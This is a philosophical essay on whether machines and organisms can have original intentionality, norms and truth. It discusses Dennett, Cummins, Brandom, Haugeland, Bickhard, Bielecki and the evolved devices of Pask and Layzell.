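Dennett's case for treating people like the coin tester starts with someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. A capsule in a fixed place could not escape a threat such as a new motorway, so the sleeper has a giant robot built to carry it. Since the sleeper can't steer, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may meet other robots carrying sleepers and has to work out when to cooperate with them. It develops subsidiary goals, some of which take a century to pursue, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission. It also monitors its internal states and can report what it takes them to mean.

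If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then all of this robot's apparent thoughts get their meaning from the sleeper's purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes organisms similarly, as survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve genes. Our interests can diverge from what would preserve our genes, just as the robot's plans can diverge from the sleeper's. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, then ours is too, and its source is natural selection.

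Dretske responded that such a robot could acquire original intentionality by learning but could not have it when first created. Dennett replied that natural selection is also a process of trial and error. If learning can give meaning to an individual's states, selection should be able to do the same over the history of a species. Innate states would then be meaningful too, which Dretske did not accept.

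A stronger objection is that the argument changes the meaning of "derived". A map derives its meaning from the thoughts of people who already know about rivers and roads. Natural selection has no thoughts, as Dennett stresses, so our thoughts do not get their meaning from anything that already had meaning. On the usual definition, our thoughts therefore have original intentionality, and the argument shows only that this intentionality has a history.

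This objection defends the term "original", but it doesn't restore Searle's contrast between people and artefacts. If a history without thought can produce original intentionality in people, a suitable history might produce it in a robot too. Searle's defenders would have to explain why a history can't do this if it involves engineers with their own intentions.

Dennett would treat the floor robot's collision with the mirror the same way as Jones's encounter with the schmorse. We can predict that the robot will drive into the glass by supposing it wants to recharge and takes the charger to be where the light is. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. But we could predict the collision just as well by supposing the robot only wants to reach bright lights, in which case it has made no mistake.

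We can choose between these interpretations by asking what the robot is for, but Dennett does not think this always gives a single answer. To qualify as a thinker, the robot would need only more varied and flexible behaviour, not a special ingredient. Fewer interpretations would then make sense of what it does.

### The regress of interpreters

Bickhard's regress of interpreters also applies here. If a state has meaning only when someone interprets it, an engineer who interprets the robot's sensor reading as "charger ahead" must have a thought about the charger. That thought then needs an interpreter too. Either the series never ends and nothing has meaning, or some states have meaning without an interpreter. Searle ends the series with brain states, and Bickhard with an agent's indications of what it could do next.

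The argument counts against the view that all meaning comes from acts of interpretation, because Dennett ends the series with natural selection, which interprets nothing. One of his examples is a newly hatched cuckoo that rolls the other eggs out of the nest. Cuckoos do this because it removes competitors for food, though neither the chick nor anything else involved in the evolution of the behaviour knows that. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett compares Darwin's idea with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can calculate without knowing what arithmetic is, since in both cases something without understanding can do work that seemed to require it.

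This explains how interpreters could arise without earlier interpreters. It less clearly explains what meaning is, because Dennett also holds that when two interpretations are equally well supported, no further fact decides between them. A critic can ask who judges how well supported they are. Dennett can answer that nobody has to, because the patterns that make an interpretation useful exist whether or not anyone notices them.

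An interpreter has to assume that the system is rational or well designed, and rationality and good design are already norms. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, warns that this is circular. Cognitive scientists use representations to explain how people manage to be rational, so they can't also use rationality to explain what representation is.

Dennett could avoid the circle by saying natural selection sets the standard of good design. His view would then be close to Millikan's, and interpreters would discover norms rather than create them. But Dennett thinks selection often leaves functions unsettled. The panda's "thumb", for example, is a wrist bone that now serves as a thumb, and he denies there is a deeper fact about whether it is really a wrist bone or a thumb.

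### The toy car and its card

Cummins explains error by distinguishing a representation's content from its target, the thing it is supposed to represent on a particular occasion. An error occurs when the target does not fit the content.

Cummins illustrates this with a chess program that represents positions as grids of pieces. To choose a move, it needs a grid for the position that would follow a certain series of moves by both players. It constructs the wrong grid, which matches a stalemate, and so rejects its own move in that series. The target is the position that would actually follow, and the content is the stalemate. The grid's content does not depend on what the program needed the grid for, so content and target can differ.

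Cummins holds that the function of producing a representation determines its target, while its content is intrinsic and does not depend on how the system uses it. Content consists in a match between structures. For example, a slotted card can steer a toy car through a maze. A peg connected to the wheels sits in the slot, and as the card moves through the car, the bends in the slot push the peg from side to side and turn the wheels. Each card represents the mazes whose turns match its slot. If someone puts a card for one maze in a car that is about to enter another, the card misrepresents the second maze, whatever caused the person to choose it.

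*Representation and unexploited content* argues that a theory of content should also allow for content that a system cannot yet use. For instance, the slot has as many left turns as the maze, although nothing in the car counts them. If someone added a counter, the car could use information that the card already contained. The article argues that teleosemantics can't account for such content.

Bickhard thinks the distinction between target and content is roughly right and compares it with his own distinction between contact and content. But he objects that the car's aim of getting through the maze belongs to the observer.

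He also denies that the card has one relevant structure. If the car had a magnetic head that read a pattern along the edge of the slot, the shape of the slot would no longer matter. This objection does not depend on observers, because whether the car has a peg or a magnetic head is a fact about the car. But it suggests that content depends on how the system uses the card, which Cummins denies.

The objection about the car's aim is more serious. A structural match determines what the card would correctly represent, but it doesn't determine the card's target, which is what the card is supposed to represent. Cummins says that functions determine targets. But on the account of functions he defended in 1975, a part's function depends on which capacity an investigator wants to explain, so an investigator who wanted to explain crashes could choose a different target.

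Suppose the floor robot draws a map of the room and, because of the reflection, marks the charger on the wrong wall. On Cummins's account, the map represents a room with a charger on that wall, and it does so independently of any observer. The map is in error because its target is the actual room. For the error to be the robot's own, something other than the engineers' plans would have to make the actual room the map's target.

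### Giving and asking for reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that representing something as true or false requires a place in a social practice. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he describes John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric light. John calls a tie green, but when a friend takes it outside, it turns out to be blue. Back in the shop, John learns to say only that the tie looks green. He has the same response as before, but he no longer endorses the claim that it is green.

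Sellars concluded that knowing a tie is green takes more than reliably saying "green" when green things are present. A person must also know something about when such responses can be trusted, and be able to justify what they say. The floor robot has no equivalent of "looks", since it cannot register a bright light without concluding that the charger is there.

In later work, Sellars distinguished what ought to be from what someone ought to do. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, which means that the people who look after the clock ought to make sure they do. Children are like the clock at first, when adults correct their use of "red", but they grow up to correct themselves and others. The floor robot ought to reach its charger, but like the clock, it has no obligation of its own. If anyone has done something wrong, it is the person who left the mirror there.

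Robert Brandom developed Sellars's view in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He compares a child who calls something red with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. They may respond equally reliably, but only the child can treat the thing's being red as a reason to call it coloured and not green. For Brandom, making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. If someone claims that the charger is by the far wall, a listener can point out the mirror, and the speaker must then defend the claim or withdraw it. Each participant keeps a kind of score of what the others are committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. The content of a claim consists in the reasons that would support it and the conclusions that would follow from it.

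Brandom connects this to another version of the regress, from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If following a rule required interpreting it, the interpretation would be another rule that needed interpreting. A rule also cannot be just a regularity in what people do, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities. This resembles the disjunction problem, since an apparent mistake always counts as correct under some regularity. Brandom answers that people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect before anyone states a rule.

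For Brandom, a community can be wrong, because its verdict doesn't decide what is true. If everyone took whales to be fish, nobody would correct a person who said so, but the claim would still be false. Each participant distinguishes what others accept from what that participant takes to be true, and can do so even when everyone else shares a belief.

Another difficulty is explaining what it means to treat a performance as incorrect. If it only means tending to punish the performance, it is just a regularity in behaviour. Brandom holds instead that people can do it correctly or incorrectly, which means it already involves a norm. He does not try to explain norms in terms of anything that lacks them, so his account doesn't tell us how norms first arose in a world without any. It also implies that a frog snapping at a pellet has no false belief, because frogs can't give reasons.

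On this account, a machine could qualify whatever it is made of and whether or not it keeps itself alive. The floor robot would have to answer challenges, withdraw claims it couldn't defend and challenge the claims of others. Other participants would also have to hold the robot, and not just its manufacturer, responsible for its claims. Fitting it with a loudspeaker that announced "charger ahead" would only make it like Brandom's parrot. Language models already produce reasons on request, though it is disputed whether they take on commitments by doing so.

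### Caring about getting it right

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, thought that taking part in such a practice was not enough. In 1979 he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He later developed this idea in his essay *Truth and Rule-Following*, which begins with games such as chess and goes on to science.

A piece of wood is a rook only within a practice in which players insist that rooks move in certain ways. If a rook appears to have moved diagonally, a serious player can't simply accept it and has to look again or find out whether someone knocked the board. If such things kept happening and nobody could put them right, the game would no longer be chess. Similarly, scientists have to check a measurement that conflicts with a law they rely on. If the conflict persists, they may have to revise the law or even give up their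 theory.

Haugeland held that people can respond to the world as something that might prove them wrong only if they refuse to tolerate conflicts between their beliefs and the evidence. This refusal has to be their own commitment, not obedience to a community, because a community's members could all conform to one another while ignoring the evidence.

The floor robot could easily encounter this kind of conflict if its wheel counters showed that the charger was behind it while its light sensor showed that the charger was ahead. The original robot would drive on. Engineers could build one that stopped, tested both sensors and corrected its map, but Haugeland would still ask whether getting the map right mattered to the robot.

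A critic can reply that if the robot refuses to accept conflicts and does whatever is needed to resolve them, "caring" adds nothing. Enactivists face the same objection when they move from need to concern. Haugeland's answer was that people who care stake something of themselves on their standards. Someone who has to abandon a theory after spending a career on it loses a way of life, even though they stay alive. A robot could therefore care without having a metabolism, but it would need a project of its own that could fail in this way.

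## Whether survival can ground truth

Haugeland's scientist can lose a way of life and stay alive, whereas for interactivists and enactivists, norms begin with staying alive. They infer that a system that keeps itself going has a standard it can fail to meet. Interactivists also infer from some of its failures that the system was wrong about the world. One can accept the first inference and reject the second, as many enactivists do.

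### A flame under a glass

If someone puts a glass over a burning candle, the oxygen runs low and the flame goes out. Anyone reading by the candle has lost their light. If nobody was using the light, a reaction has stopped, but it is hard to say what has gone wrong. *Living systems* observes that nobody describes a candle flame as consuming wax because it seeks to preserve its existence, just as nobody thinks that lightning chooses its path to the ground. On this view, the flame has not failed at anything when it goes out.

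In Bickhard's account, things are functional relative to the stability they contribute to, but he does not claim that stability is itself normative. The draught that feeds the flame is functional relative to the flame's persistence. But the glass that smothers it is equally functional relative to the flame's going out, so we still need a reason to count the draught as helping and the glass as harming. Unlike an atom, the flame needs upkeep, but that does not mean the upkeep is supposed to happen. A glacier also lasts only while enough snow falls on it, and nobody thinks that the snow is supposed to fall.

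An organisational theorist will answer that the parts of a cell produce one another, whereas a glacier does not make its own snow. Suppose that parts A and B make each other, so that both would disappear if A stopped working. This causal relation is more complex than the glacier's dependence on snow, but it still doesn't follow that A is supposed to make B.

The theorist could instead follow Millikan and offer a theoretical definition, on which what a part is supposed to do is what the closed organisation needs from it. The definition would be justified by helping to explain why the part exists and why the body declines without it. Such norms are descriptive rather than prescriptive, so the claim that the organism's survival is good would have to be added as a separate premise.

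The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies (2014), in *Functions*, restates the more radical argument of his book *Norms of Nature*, that biology can do without such norms. He thinks that hearts have the function of circulating blood relative to an organism's capacity to stay alive, and that they would have this function even if there were no minds. He disagrees with Searle, who makes functions depend on what people value. But he denies that a heart that stops fails to meet any standard in nature. He thinks people call it defective because it violates their informed expectations about hearts.

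Davies directs this argument at theories of selection, but it applies just as well to self-maintenance. If people fault a heart only because it surprised them, though, Davies needs to explain why they don't fault storms for the same reason. Forecasters have well-informed expectations about hurricanes, but when one dies out early, they fault the forecast and not the hurricane.

### Too many functions

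A hurricane also helps keep itself going. As moist air rises, its water vapor condenses and releases heat. The heat makes the air rise faster, which draws in more moist air from over the sea. If anything that helps a far-from-equilibrium process continue serves a function, then the inflow of air serves a function for the hurricane. Bickhard accepts this result for candle flames, so he has little reason to reject it for storms.

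Accidents cause a related problem, which Bickhard acknowledges. Suppose a soldier trips and falls into a ditch just before a shell explodes. The fall helps keep him alive, so by Bickhard's basic definition it serves a function. Bickhard can still deny that tripping has a function, because he distinguishes serving a function from having one, and nothing else in the soldier's body depends on his tripping. But this distinction does not exclude the hurricane, because its rising air depends on the inflow.

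Davies's causal-role functions are open to a similar charge. Metapsychology's *Norms of Nature*, a review of his book, gives the example of heart sounds, which help doctors make diagnoses, although few people would call that a function of the heart. Davies responds by restricting functions to systems with a hierarchy of parts and requiring a mechanism at each level. Extra functions are less of a problem for him than for Bickhard, because Davies's functions carry no norms, while each function Bickhard admits adds a standard.

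Closure of constraints is a stricter test. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda criticises the organisational account but grants that it separates living cells from flames and hurricanes. Justin Garson argues that the account is still too permissive, citing panic disorder. A racing heart frightens someone, and the fear makes the heart race faster. Each helps to maintain the other, but the fear is not supposed to keep the attack going.

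Organisational theorists can reply that the attack lacks full closure because it does not build or repair the heart and brain on which it depends. This seems right, but it is awkward for enactivists who think that habits have norms of their own, since a habit of smoking doesn't build the smoker's neurons either.

### Goals that do not serve survival

Fulda's main objection is that being necessary for survival is different from being required by a goal. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle jumps left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had jumped right. Each turn is appropriate to the goal of catching the gazelle, but the cheetah's existence does not depend on any particular turn. An animal can also survive failing to catch an insect or failing to lower its temperature slightly. Fulda argues that if survival is the only standard, these do not count as failures.

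Adaptivity answers part of this objection, because an adaptive system responds to dangerous trends well before they kill it. Viability also allows for degrees of failure. If a body has to clear 100 units of waste an hour, a kidney that clears 60 works, but too slowly, and a kidney that clears none does not work at all. Both fall short while the animal is still alive. This helps less with the insect than with kidneys, because going without the insect may never harm the animal, whereas the waste would eventually kill it.

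Other activities shorten life. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver and die after spawning. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies because the sting tears away from its body. Organisational theorists respond by treating parents and offspring as stages of a single, larger organisation that reproduction maintains. One could treat the bee as part of its colony in the same way.

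Enlarging the system preserves the functions of spawning and stinging, but the bee's sting then succeeds by the colony's standard even though it fails by the bee's. The standard that explains the sting is therefore no longer the individual's own. Theorists also risk choosing the system's boundaries to suit functions that biologists have already recognised.

Fulda proposes to define agency by behaviour. Physicists can describe how viscous fluids such as honey, water and milk flow without mentioning their molecules. Similarly, he defines an agent by its goals, the responses available to it, and the ways its surroundings help or hinder it. Closure of constraints then explains how organisms manage to be agents, but it does not define agency. This definition accommodates the insect and the salmon. But Fulda defines his three notions in terms of one another and accepts borderline cases, so he has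 stopped trying to derive goals from survival.

Bickhard answers that self-maintenance comes in degrees. He places the flame at the bottom of an open-ended hierarchy of autonomy, whose more autonomous members can maintain themselves across wider ranges of conditions. The bacterium is better at lasting than the flame, and it also has a switch that changes its behaviour when its circumstances get worse. The switch lasts only because the cell does. This second difference offers a reply to the objection that being better at lasting does not make lasting a standard.

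The bacterium's persistence therefore helps to explain its structure and behaviour, which is a reason to assess its swimming by whether it helps the cell persist rather than by how much heat it gives off. This explanatory role is enough for a descriptive norm, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to want the bacterium to survive.

### When a false alarm saves a life

Even if survival sets a standard, an activity can fall short of it without anything being false. Bickhard himself relies on this distinction in the case of the poisoned cell, whose error is only functional. But he moves quickly from function to truth, writing that activities which contribute to a system's autonomy are true to their nature, while those that fail to do so are "false, or unfaithful, to that nature". A buckled bicycle wheel is out of true in this sense, but it doesn't misrepresent anything.

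A ground squirrel hears a rustle and dives into its burrow. If we assume for now that the state that sends it there represents a snake in the grass, four things could happen.

| | The squirrel survives | The squirrel dies |
|---|---|---|
| **True:** there is a snake | It gets away from the snake | Rain has washed earth into the burrow, and the snake catches it |
| **False:** the wind made the rustle | The dive saves it from a hawk that it had not noticed | A weasel is waiting in the burrow |

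If truth were the same as success, the cases of the hawk and the blocked burrow would be impossible. *Truth as Survival Architecture* (2025) comes close to equating the two. It defines truth as the part of an agent's knowledge that, once it shapes the agent's organisation, reliably preserves the agent through disturbances.

The word "reliably" rules out flukes like the hawk, but some errors are regularly useful. A squirrel that dives at every rustle, like the beavers that dive at every splash, may do well even though most of its alarms are false. The definition also excludes useless truths, such as how many pebbles lie beside the burrow.

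### Which condition is the content?

An interactivist would object that the squirrel's state may be only about what would happen if the squirrel dived, not about snakes. But this still leaves several possible contents.

If the content is "diving will keep me alive", the state is true whenever the squirrel dives and survives, even if the hawk attacks, and false whenever the squirrel dives and dies. The two awkward cases disappear, but only because truth now coincides with success. The truth norm is then the same as the functional norm, except that it also applies to dives the squirrel never makes.

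If the content is "diving will lead to darkness", which is closer to Bickhard's idea of an indicated inner outcome, truth and survival again fail to match, though in different cases. The state is true in the weasel case, because the squirrel reaches the dark burrow before it dies. It is false when earth blocks the entrance, even though there is a snake. The squirrel's record of successful and unsuccessful dives is the same on all three interpretations, so success alone does not determine what the state represents.

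The number of conditions behind each success makes this worse. The dive works only if the burrow is open and empty, the squirrel's legs are sound and there is enough air underground. Call these conditions p₁ to pₙ. If the dive fails, all that follows is

not-p₁ or not-p₂ or … or not-pₙ.

This formula does not single out one condition as the presupposition. Bickhard mentions sufficient oxygen in the atmosphere as a condition on which functions can depend. If every such condition belongs to the content, each dive implicitly represents the air as breathable. If only one belongs to it, something other than success has to select that one. The difficulty goes beyond the squirrel's ignorance, because even an observer who knew that earth had blocked the burrow could not tell whether the squirrel had represented the burrow as open or had represented nothing about it.

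Bickhard can accept that the squirrel's content is unspecific, and say that more specific content comes with a web of further indications. Neander instead narrows the content to whatever the sensory system that produced the state has the function of responding to. Both proposals may work, but each derives truth conditions from success plus something else.

### Hutto and Myin's objection

Hutto and Myin doubt that any such addition will be enough. They start from the point that defeated the correspondence account, which is that one thing can vary reliably with another without representing anything as being the case. Teleosemanticists add biological functions to this covariation. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin reply that we can fully explain how creatures respond to the world in ways that selection has favoured without mentioning content. If we know that a frog's visual system responds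 to flies and guides its tongue, and that this helped its ancestors eat, it is unclear what we would learn by adding that the system represents that there is a fly.

They also think that biological functions supply the wrong kind of norm, because something can fail at its function without representing anything falsely. A mechanism for catching flies fails if it catches a pellet, but a heart that doesn't pump properly also fails, and we don't call its beat false.

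Hutto and Myin grant that the frog's response is directed at flies, and they call this directedness "ur-intentionality". In their view, thoughts that can be true or false depend on social practices, much as Brandom holds. Hutto's earlier paper *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* still used the word "content" for states with suitable biological functions, but did not attribute truth conditions to them.

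A social practice could add a standard for judging an alarm that is independent of how useful the alarm was. Suppose a lookout at a picnic shouts "Snake!", everyone runs, and a boulder lands where they were sitting. They will be grateful for the shout and still say there was no snake. No standard so clearly independent of usefulness seems to apply to the squirrel's alarm.

A teleosemanticist can answer that a signal's truth condition comes from whatever condition explains why the signal's users succeeded in the past, not from covariation. A signal can occur when that condition does not hold. If that is all falsehood requires, the squirrel's alarm can be false without anyone to criticise it. Hutto and Myin can accept every fact in this account and still ask why the signal represents the explanatory condition, when it could just be a condition under which the response is useful.

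Interactivists answer that content lies in what an agent is prepared for. Someone walking downstairs in the dark may expect one more step than there is, so their foot hits the floor too soon. Their readiness suited some staircases but not this one. Bickhard counts that as already a simple case of falsehood, while Hutto and Myin see only a readiness that didn't fit the situation. They also require content to make finer distinctions than a list of situations can. "There is a snake" and "there is a legless reptile with a forked tongue" might be true in all the same places around the burrow and still differ in meaning. The set C(a, o), which contains the environments where action a yields outcome o, cannot capture that difference, although the choice of a and o may capture part of it.

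The same demand is also a problem for Hutto and Myin's own position. Before there was any content, human ancestors could only behave in certain ways and reward or punish one another's behaviour. If such a history can produce states that are true or false, it is unclear why a history of selection or individual learning never could. If it can't, social practices don't explain content either. Hutto and Myin can reply that only a social practice separates being correct from being useful, as at the picnic. But that shows how a community can uphold a truth norm, not that nothing else could establish one.

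### Truth as a matched prediction

In *The Systemic Concept of Contextual Truth*, the computer scientist Andrzej Bielecki (2020) defines truth in a way that does not require a community. He builds on a theory of autonomous systems by the Polish cybernetician Marian Mazur. Such a system sets its own goals and stores a model of its environment. It uses the model to plan an action, predicts the inner state that success would bring, acts, and compares the prediction with the state it reaches. For instance, a hungry fox predicts, though not necessarily consciously, that it will be full after catching a rabbit.

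In symbols, let s* be the predicted inner state, s the state that the agent reaches, and ε the largest difference that it tolerates. The model is adequate for the goal if

distance(s*, s) ≤ ε.

Bielecki defines truth in the context of that goal as this adequacy. If the difference is too large, the agent should revise or replace its model. This resembles Bickhard's comparison of indicated and actual outcomes, but Bielecki assesses a whole model, and always relative to a goal.

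A model can therefore be too detailed. Bielecki imagines one unmanned vehicle chasing another at about 50 kilometres an hour. Classical physics is adequate because relativity would change the calculation by only about one part in a million billion. For spaceships at 0.7 times the speed of light, the relativistic factor is about 1.4, and the classical model fails. Including relativity in the vehicle's model would slow the agent down, but it would not make the model false in the ordinary sense.

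Bielecki describes his scheme as unfailing and compares it to the rules of inference in logic, but the squirrel example shows that it can fail. When the wind makes the rustle and the hawk misses, the squirrel correctly predicts that it will be safe and calm in its burrow, so its model passes the test although there was no snake. The model would also have passed if there had been no hawk, so a squirrel that always runs may never discover that its alarms are false. In the weasel case, the squirrel dies and so cannot compare its prediction with the outcome.

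Bielecki builds a definition of knowledge on this scheme. An agent knows something if it can use that item of its model to plan an action that achieves some goal under some conditions, and if it has carried out the plan and reached the inner state it predicted. Even more strangely, this definition implies that the squirrel that fled from the wind knew there was a snake.

Bad luck causes trouble in the other direction. Bielecki notes that only about one cheetah attack in seven succeeds, so a cheetah should not revise its model after a single failure. He suggests that it should do so when it faces starvation. But if attacks are independent, a cheetah whose model is as good as any cheetah's can be will fail ten times in a row with probability

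(6/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or about one time in five. A thin cheetah would also have to revise its model sooner than a fat one with exactly the same model and the same record. How much fat a cheetah carries affects how long it can afford to be wrong, but not whether it is wrong.

Bielecki recognises an objective truth, which he writes with a capital T, in addition to truth as successful prediction. He compares each successful task to one cross-section in a medical scan. A person can combine many such sections, for example by studying a forest under a microscope, on foot and from the air. Bielecki can therefore say that there was objectively no snake. But then the state of the grass determines whether the squirrel was right, and comparing inner states is only a fallible way of finding out.

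The comparison has obvious uses in robotics as a way to find errors. *The problem of scene understanding by artificial autonomous agents* (Bielecka and Bielecki, 2025) treats it as necessary for genuine understanding of a scene. One of the paper's examples is a strawberry-harvesting robot that has to distinguish a person in its path from a shadow it can drive over. If the robot mistakes a shadow for a person and stops, it correctly predicts that there will be no collision, so the comparison reveals no error. A robot that also had to finish the row on time could detect that something had gone wrong, but it would need another test to discover that the figure was a shadow.

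## Whether a designer's goals can become a machine's own

The designer of the strawberry-harvesting robot decides that it should avoid collisions, and would also have to decide that it should finish its rows on time. The robot can compare its predictions with the results, but people set its targets. Critics of robotics and of artificial life (the attempt to build or simulate living systems) make the same objection to machines in general. They argue that machines have shown plenty of functional emergence, since much of their behaviour may be unprogrammed, but no normative emergence, since somebody always chose the criterion of success.

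The complaint is easy to accept for the earliest robots, whose builders specified the behaviour too. Between 1948 and 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two electronic tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, and wired in the reflexes that produced their behaviour. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, the tortoises approached moderate light, backed away from obstacles and bright light, and stood still only to recharge. When their batteries ran low, they headed for bright light instead, which led them into the hutch where they could recharge.

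Machines that learn or evolve are harder to judge. One process varies what the machine does, and another keeps some variations and discards the rest. The variations can surprise the engineers, but choosing among them requires a criterion, and critics argue that the resulting successes and failures belong to whoever supplied it. Two unusual devices test this argument because they developed senses that their makers did not design.

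### An ear grown in a dish

Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), wanted to make controllers from materials that would develop their functions over time. In *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Bird and Di Paolo describe a device he worked on in the late 1950s. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a supply that delivered a limited current. Where the current was strongest, iron came out of the solution and formed a thread between electrodes. The thread conducted better than the liquid around it, so it carried more current and grew, while threads without current dissolved in the acidic solution. Because the supply was limited, current flowing through one thread was unavailable to the others.

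The network of threads had a crude memory. If Pask changed the distribution of current, a new network slowly formed. If he then restored the old distribution, the threads tended to grow back as before. The longer a network had been stable, the more slowly it broke down.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his friend Stafford Beer, who did operations research for a steel company, cut pieces out of some threads and watched them grow back. They wanted a harder test, so Pask suggested making it a "survival requirement" for the cell to respond to sound, although he had built nothing into it to detect sound. They connected one or more electrodes to a device that showed the cell's response, picked up the noise of dawn traffic with a microphone, and rewarded the cell with extra current. Pask later trained a cell to respond to a 50-hertz tone and then to distinguish it from a 100-hertz one. He grew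 other cells that could detect magnetism or differences in acidity.

The evidence about the first night is thin, because it comes from Beer's recollections, published in 2001, and he could not remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded the cell. He also leaves unclear how the microphone's signal reached the cell. If it went in through the electrodes, Pask and Beer had provided the channel themselves. The later experiments, which Pask reported in 1959, are better evidence because, according to Cariani (1998), outside vibrations reached the electrodes and threads through the liquid.

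Nobody specified which threads should grow or how they should detect a tone. But Pask and Beer decided that responding to sound would count as success, and they could instead have rewarded the cell for ignoring it.

Pask did not decide that threads dissolve without current, though, since that is a matter of chemistry. Similarly, a trainer who gives a dog biscuits for sitting decides what earns food, but not that the dog needs food. If a candle flame has a standard of its own, the threads probably do too, since each thread's current helps to maintain it. That standard would be persistence, and responding to sound would serve it only while Pask rewarded that response.

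### New senses and old criteria

Peter Cariani, a neuroscientist who has written about adaptive devices, explains what was new in Pask's cell using a scheme in which a device has sensors, effectors that act on the world, and a part that coordinates the two. An adaptive device can also evaluate its performance and adjust itself. The sensors and effectors determine how the device's internal states relate to the world, and the evaluation determines how those states relate to its goals.

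Most learning machines adjust only their coordination. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues compare this to forming new words from a fixed alphabet and, following Cariani, call the result combinatorial emergence. They compare building a new sensor to adding a letter to the alphabet, and call this creative emergence.

The difference matters in practice because learning cannot make up for information that a device's sensors do not supply. If the lamp and its reflection produce the same reading in the floor robot's only sensor, the robot cannot learn from that reading which is which. If the robot could grow a detector for the magnetic field around the charger's transformer, it could ignore the mirror. This would be a remarkable case of functional emergence, but the engineers would still have chosen the goal of reaching the charger.

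Cariani says that a device that chooses its own sensors gains a degree of "epistemic autonomy" from its designer. He credits Pask's cell, in a very limited way, with finding its own "relevance criteria", meaning the features of the world that matter for a task. Evaluative criteria, by contrast, determine whether the task has gone well. The cell found a way to use vibration, but Pask still controlled the evaluation.

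Ordinary components are unsuited to this kind of discovery. *Glamour muscles* (2023), a paper on what it means for a machine to be embodied, quotes Pask's example of an electronic valve, which takes an electrical input and amplifies it. Engineers count it as a defect if a valve also responds to temperature or vibration, whereas in Pask's cell a sensitivity to vibration could become an ear.

### The oscillator that picked up the radio

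*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes what Bird and Layzell believe is only the second device to have acquired a sensor in this way. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted a rate of 25,000 times a second, without the capacitor that engineers normally use to set it. He plugged ten transistors into a board with about 1,500 switches. A computer generated lists of switch settings, tested each list as a real circuit, and made new lists by combining and altering those that scored well.

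Layzell wrote the scoring rule. Let a be the average amplitude of the output over 20 samples and f its average frequency. Let f_min and f_max be the lowest and highest frequencies sampled, T the target frequency, and k a constant. Then

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (T − |T − f|), if f > 60 Hz,

fitness = a, if f ≤ 60 Hz.

The last bracket is largest when f equals T, and the ratio f_min / f_max equals 1 only if the frequency stays constant. The 60-hertz limit excluded the 50-hertz hum of the British mains. Layzell rewarded amplitude separately because a network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate by chance. Without some credit for any output, even noise, the search would have had nothing to improve.

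Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They appear to have amplified radio waves from nearby PCs, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. Since Layzell's 20 samples were 100 microseconds apart, a radio signal had to stay stable for only about 2 milliseconds for a circuit to score well.

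Even the successful oscillators worked in ways nobody had planned. Some stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When Layzell replaced the transistors in a typical circuit with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

Layzell set the standard for the circuits, but his rule did not quite match his purpose. He wanted oscillators, and the rule also counted the radio circuits as successes. The same mismatch can occur with the reward functions used to train AI systems. Whether a circuit met the rule or the purpose made no difference to it while it was running. A teleosemanticist could add a third standard, proper function. If some circuits left more copies because they amplified radio waves, then amplifying radio waves became a proper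 function of the copies, whatever Layzell had intended.

Bird and Layzell say that the evolved radio, like Pask's ear, determined its relation to the world and its knowledge of the world. "Knowledge" seems too strong a word for the radio. Pask's ear responded differently to different tones, whereas the radio circuit passed on a signal that happened to raise its score. Nothing in the circuit used the radio waves as a sign of anything else, so it is hard to say what the circuit could have been wrong about.

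They also argue that simulated organisms cannot acquire new senses like this. A programmer has to specify in advance how simulated events can affect a sensor, so evolution can select only among those effects. If they are right, this limits functional emergence in simulations, but it does not show that physical devices do any better with norms. Few researchers have followed up the physical approach. *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for robots that alter their sensors while in use, cites Pask's work and Adrian Thompson's evolved circuits as the main precedents.

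### Whether a robot has a world of its own

Uexküll, the biologist who held that machines follow human rules, used the word Umwelt for the world as an animal experiences it. His best-known example is a tick waiting on a branch. Butyric acid from a passing mammal's skin makes the tick let go. The touch of hair makes it move around, and warm skin makes it bore in and drink. Of the hundreds of stimuli from the mammal, these three make up the tick's Umwelt.

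It would be easy to build a robot with three sensors and three matching responses. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, argues that this robot would lack an Umwelt in the full sense, because an Umwelt includes how things seem to the animal. On his view, an organism that detects light also experiences it, and a purely functional description leaves out this real feature of the organism. He concludes that artificial systems are only partly "situated" in their surroundings.

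Emmeche also warns against mistaking a model of something for another instance of it. This is a fair warning about computer models of evolution, but it is less convincing about robots, because the floor robot really does run out of charge. Emmeche's stronger point concerns experience, and it is relevant to norms only if norms require experience. Many of the philosophers who attribute norms to bacteria do not think norms require it.

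Ziemke and Sharkey concede more to machines, noting that a robot that learns responds in ways that depend on its own past. They describe experiments by Luc Steels and Paul Vogt in which robots developed a shared vocabulary. When two robots met, they turned to scan the room and picked a nearby object, such as a box. If neither had a word for it, they made one up. If only one had a word, the other learned it, and if they had different words, one robot dropped its own. The words spread through the group, although nobody had chosen them.

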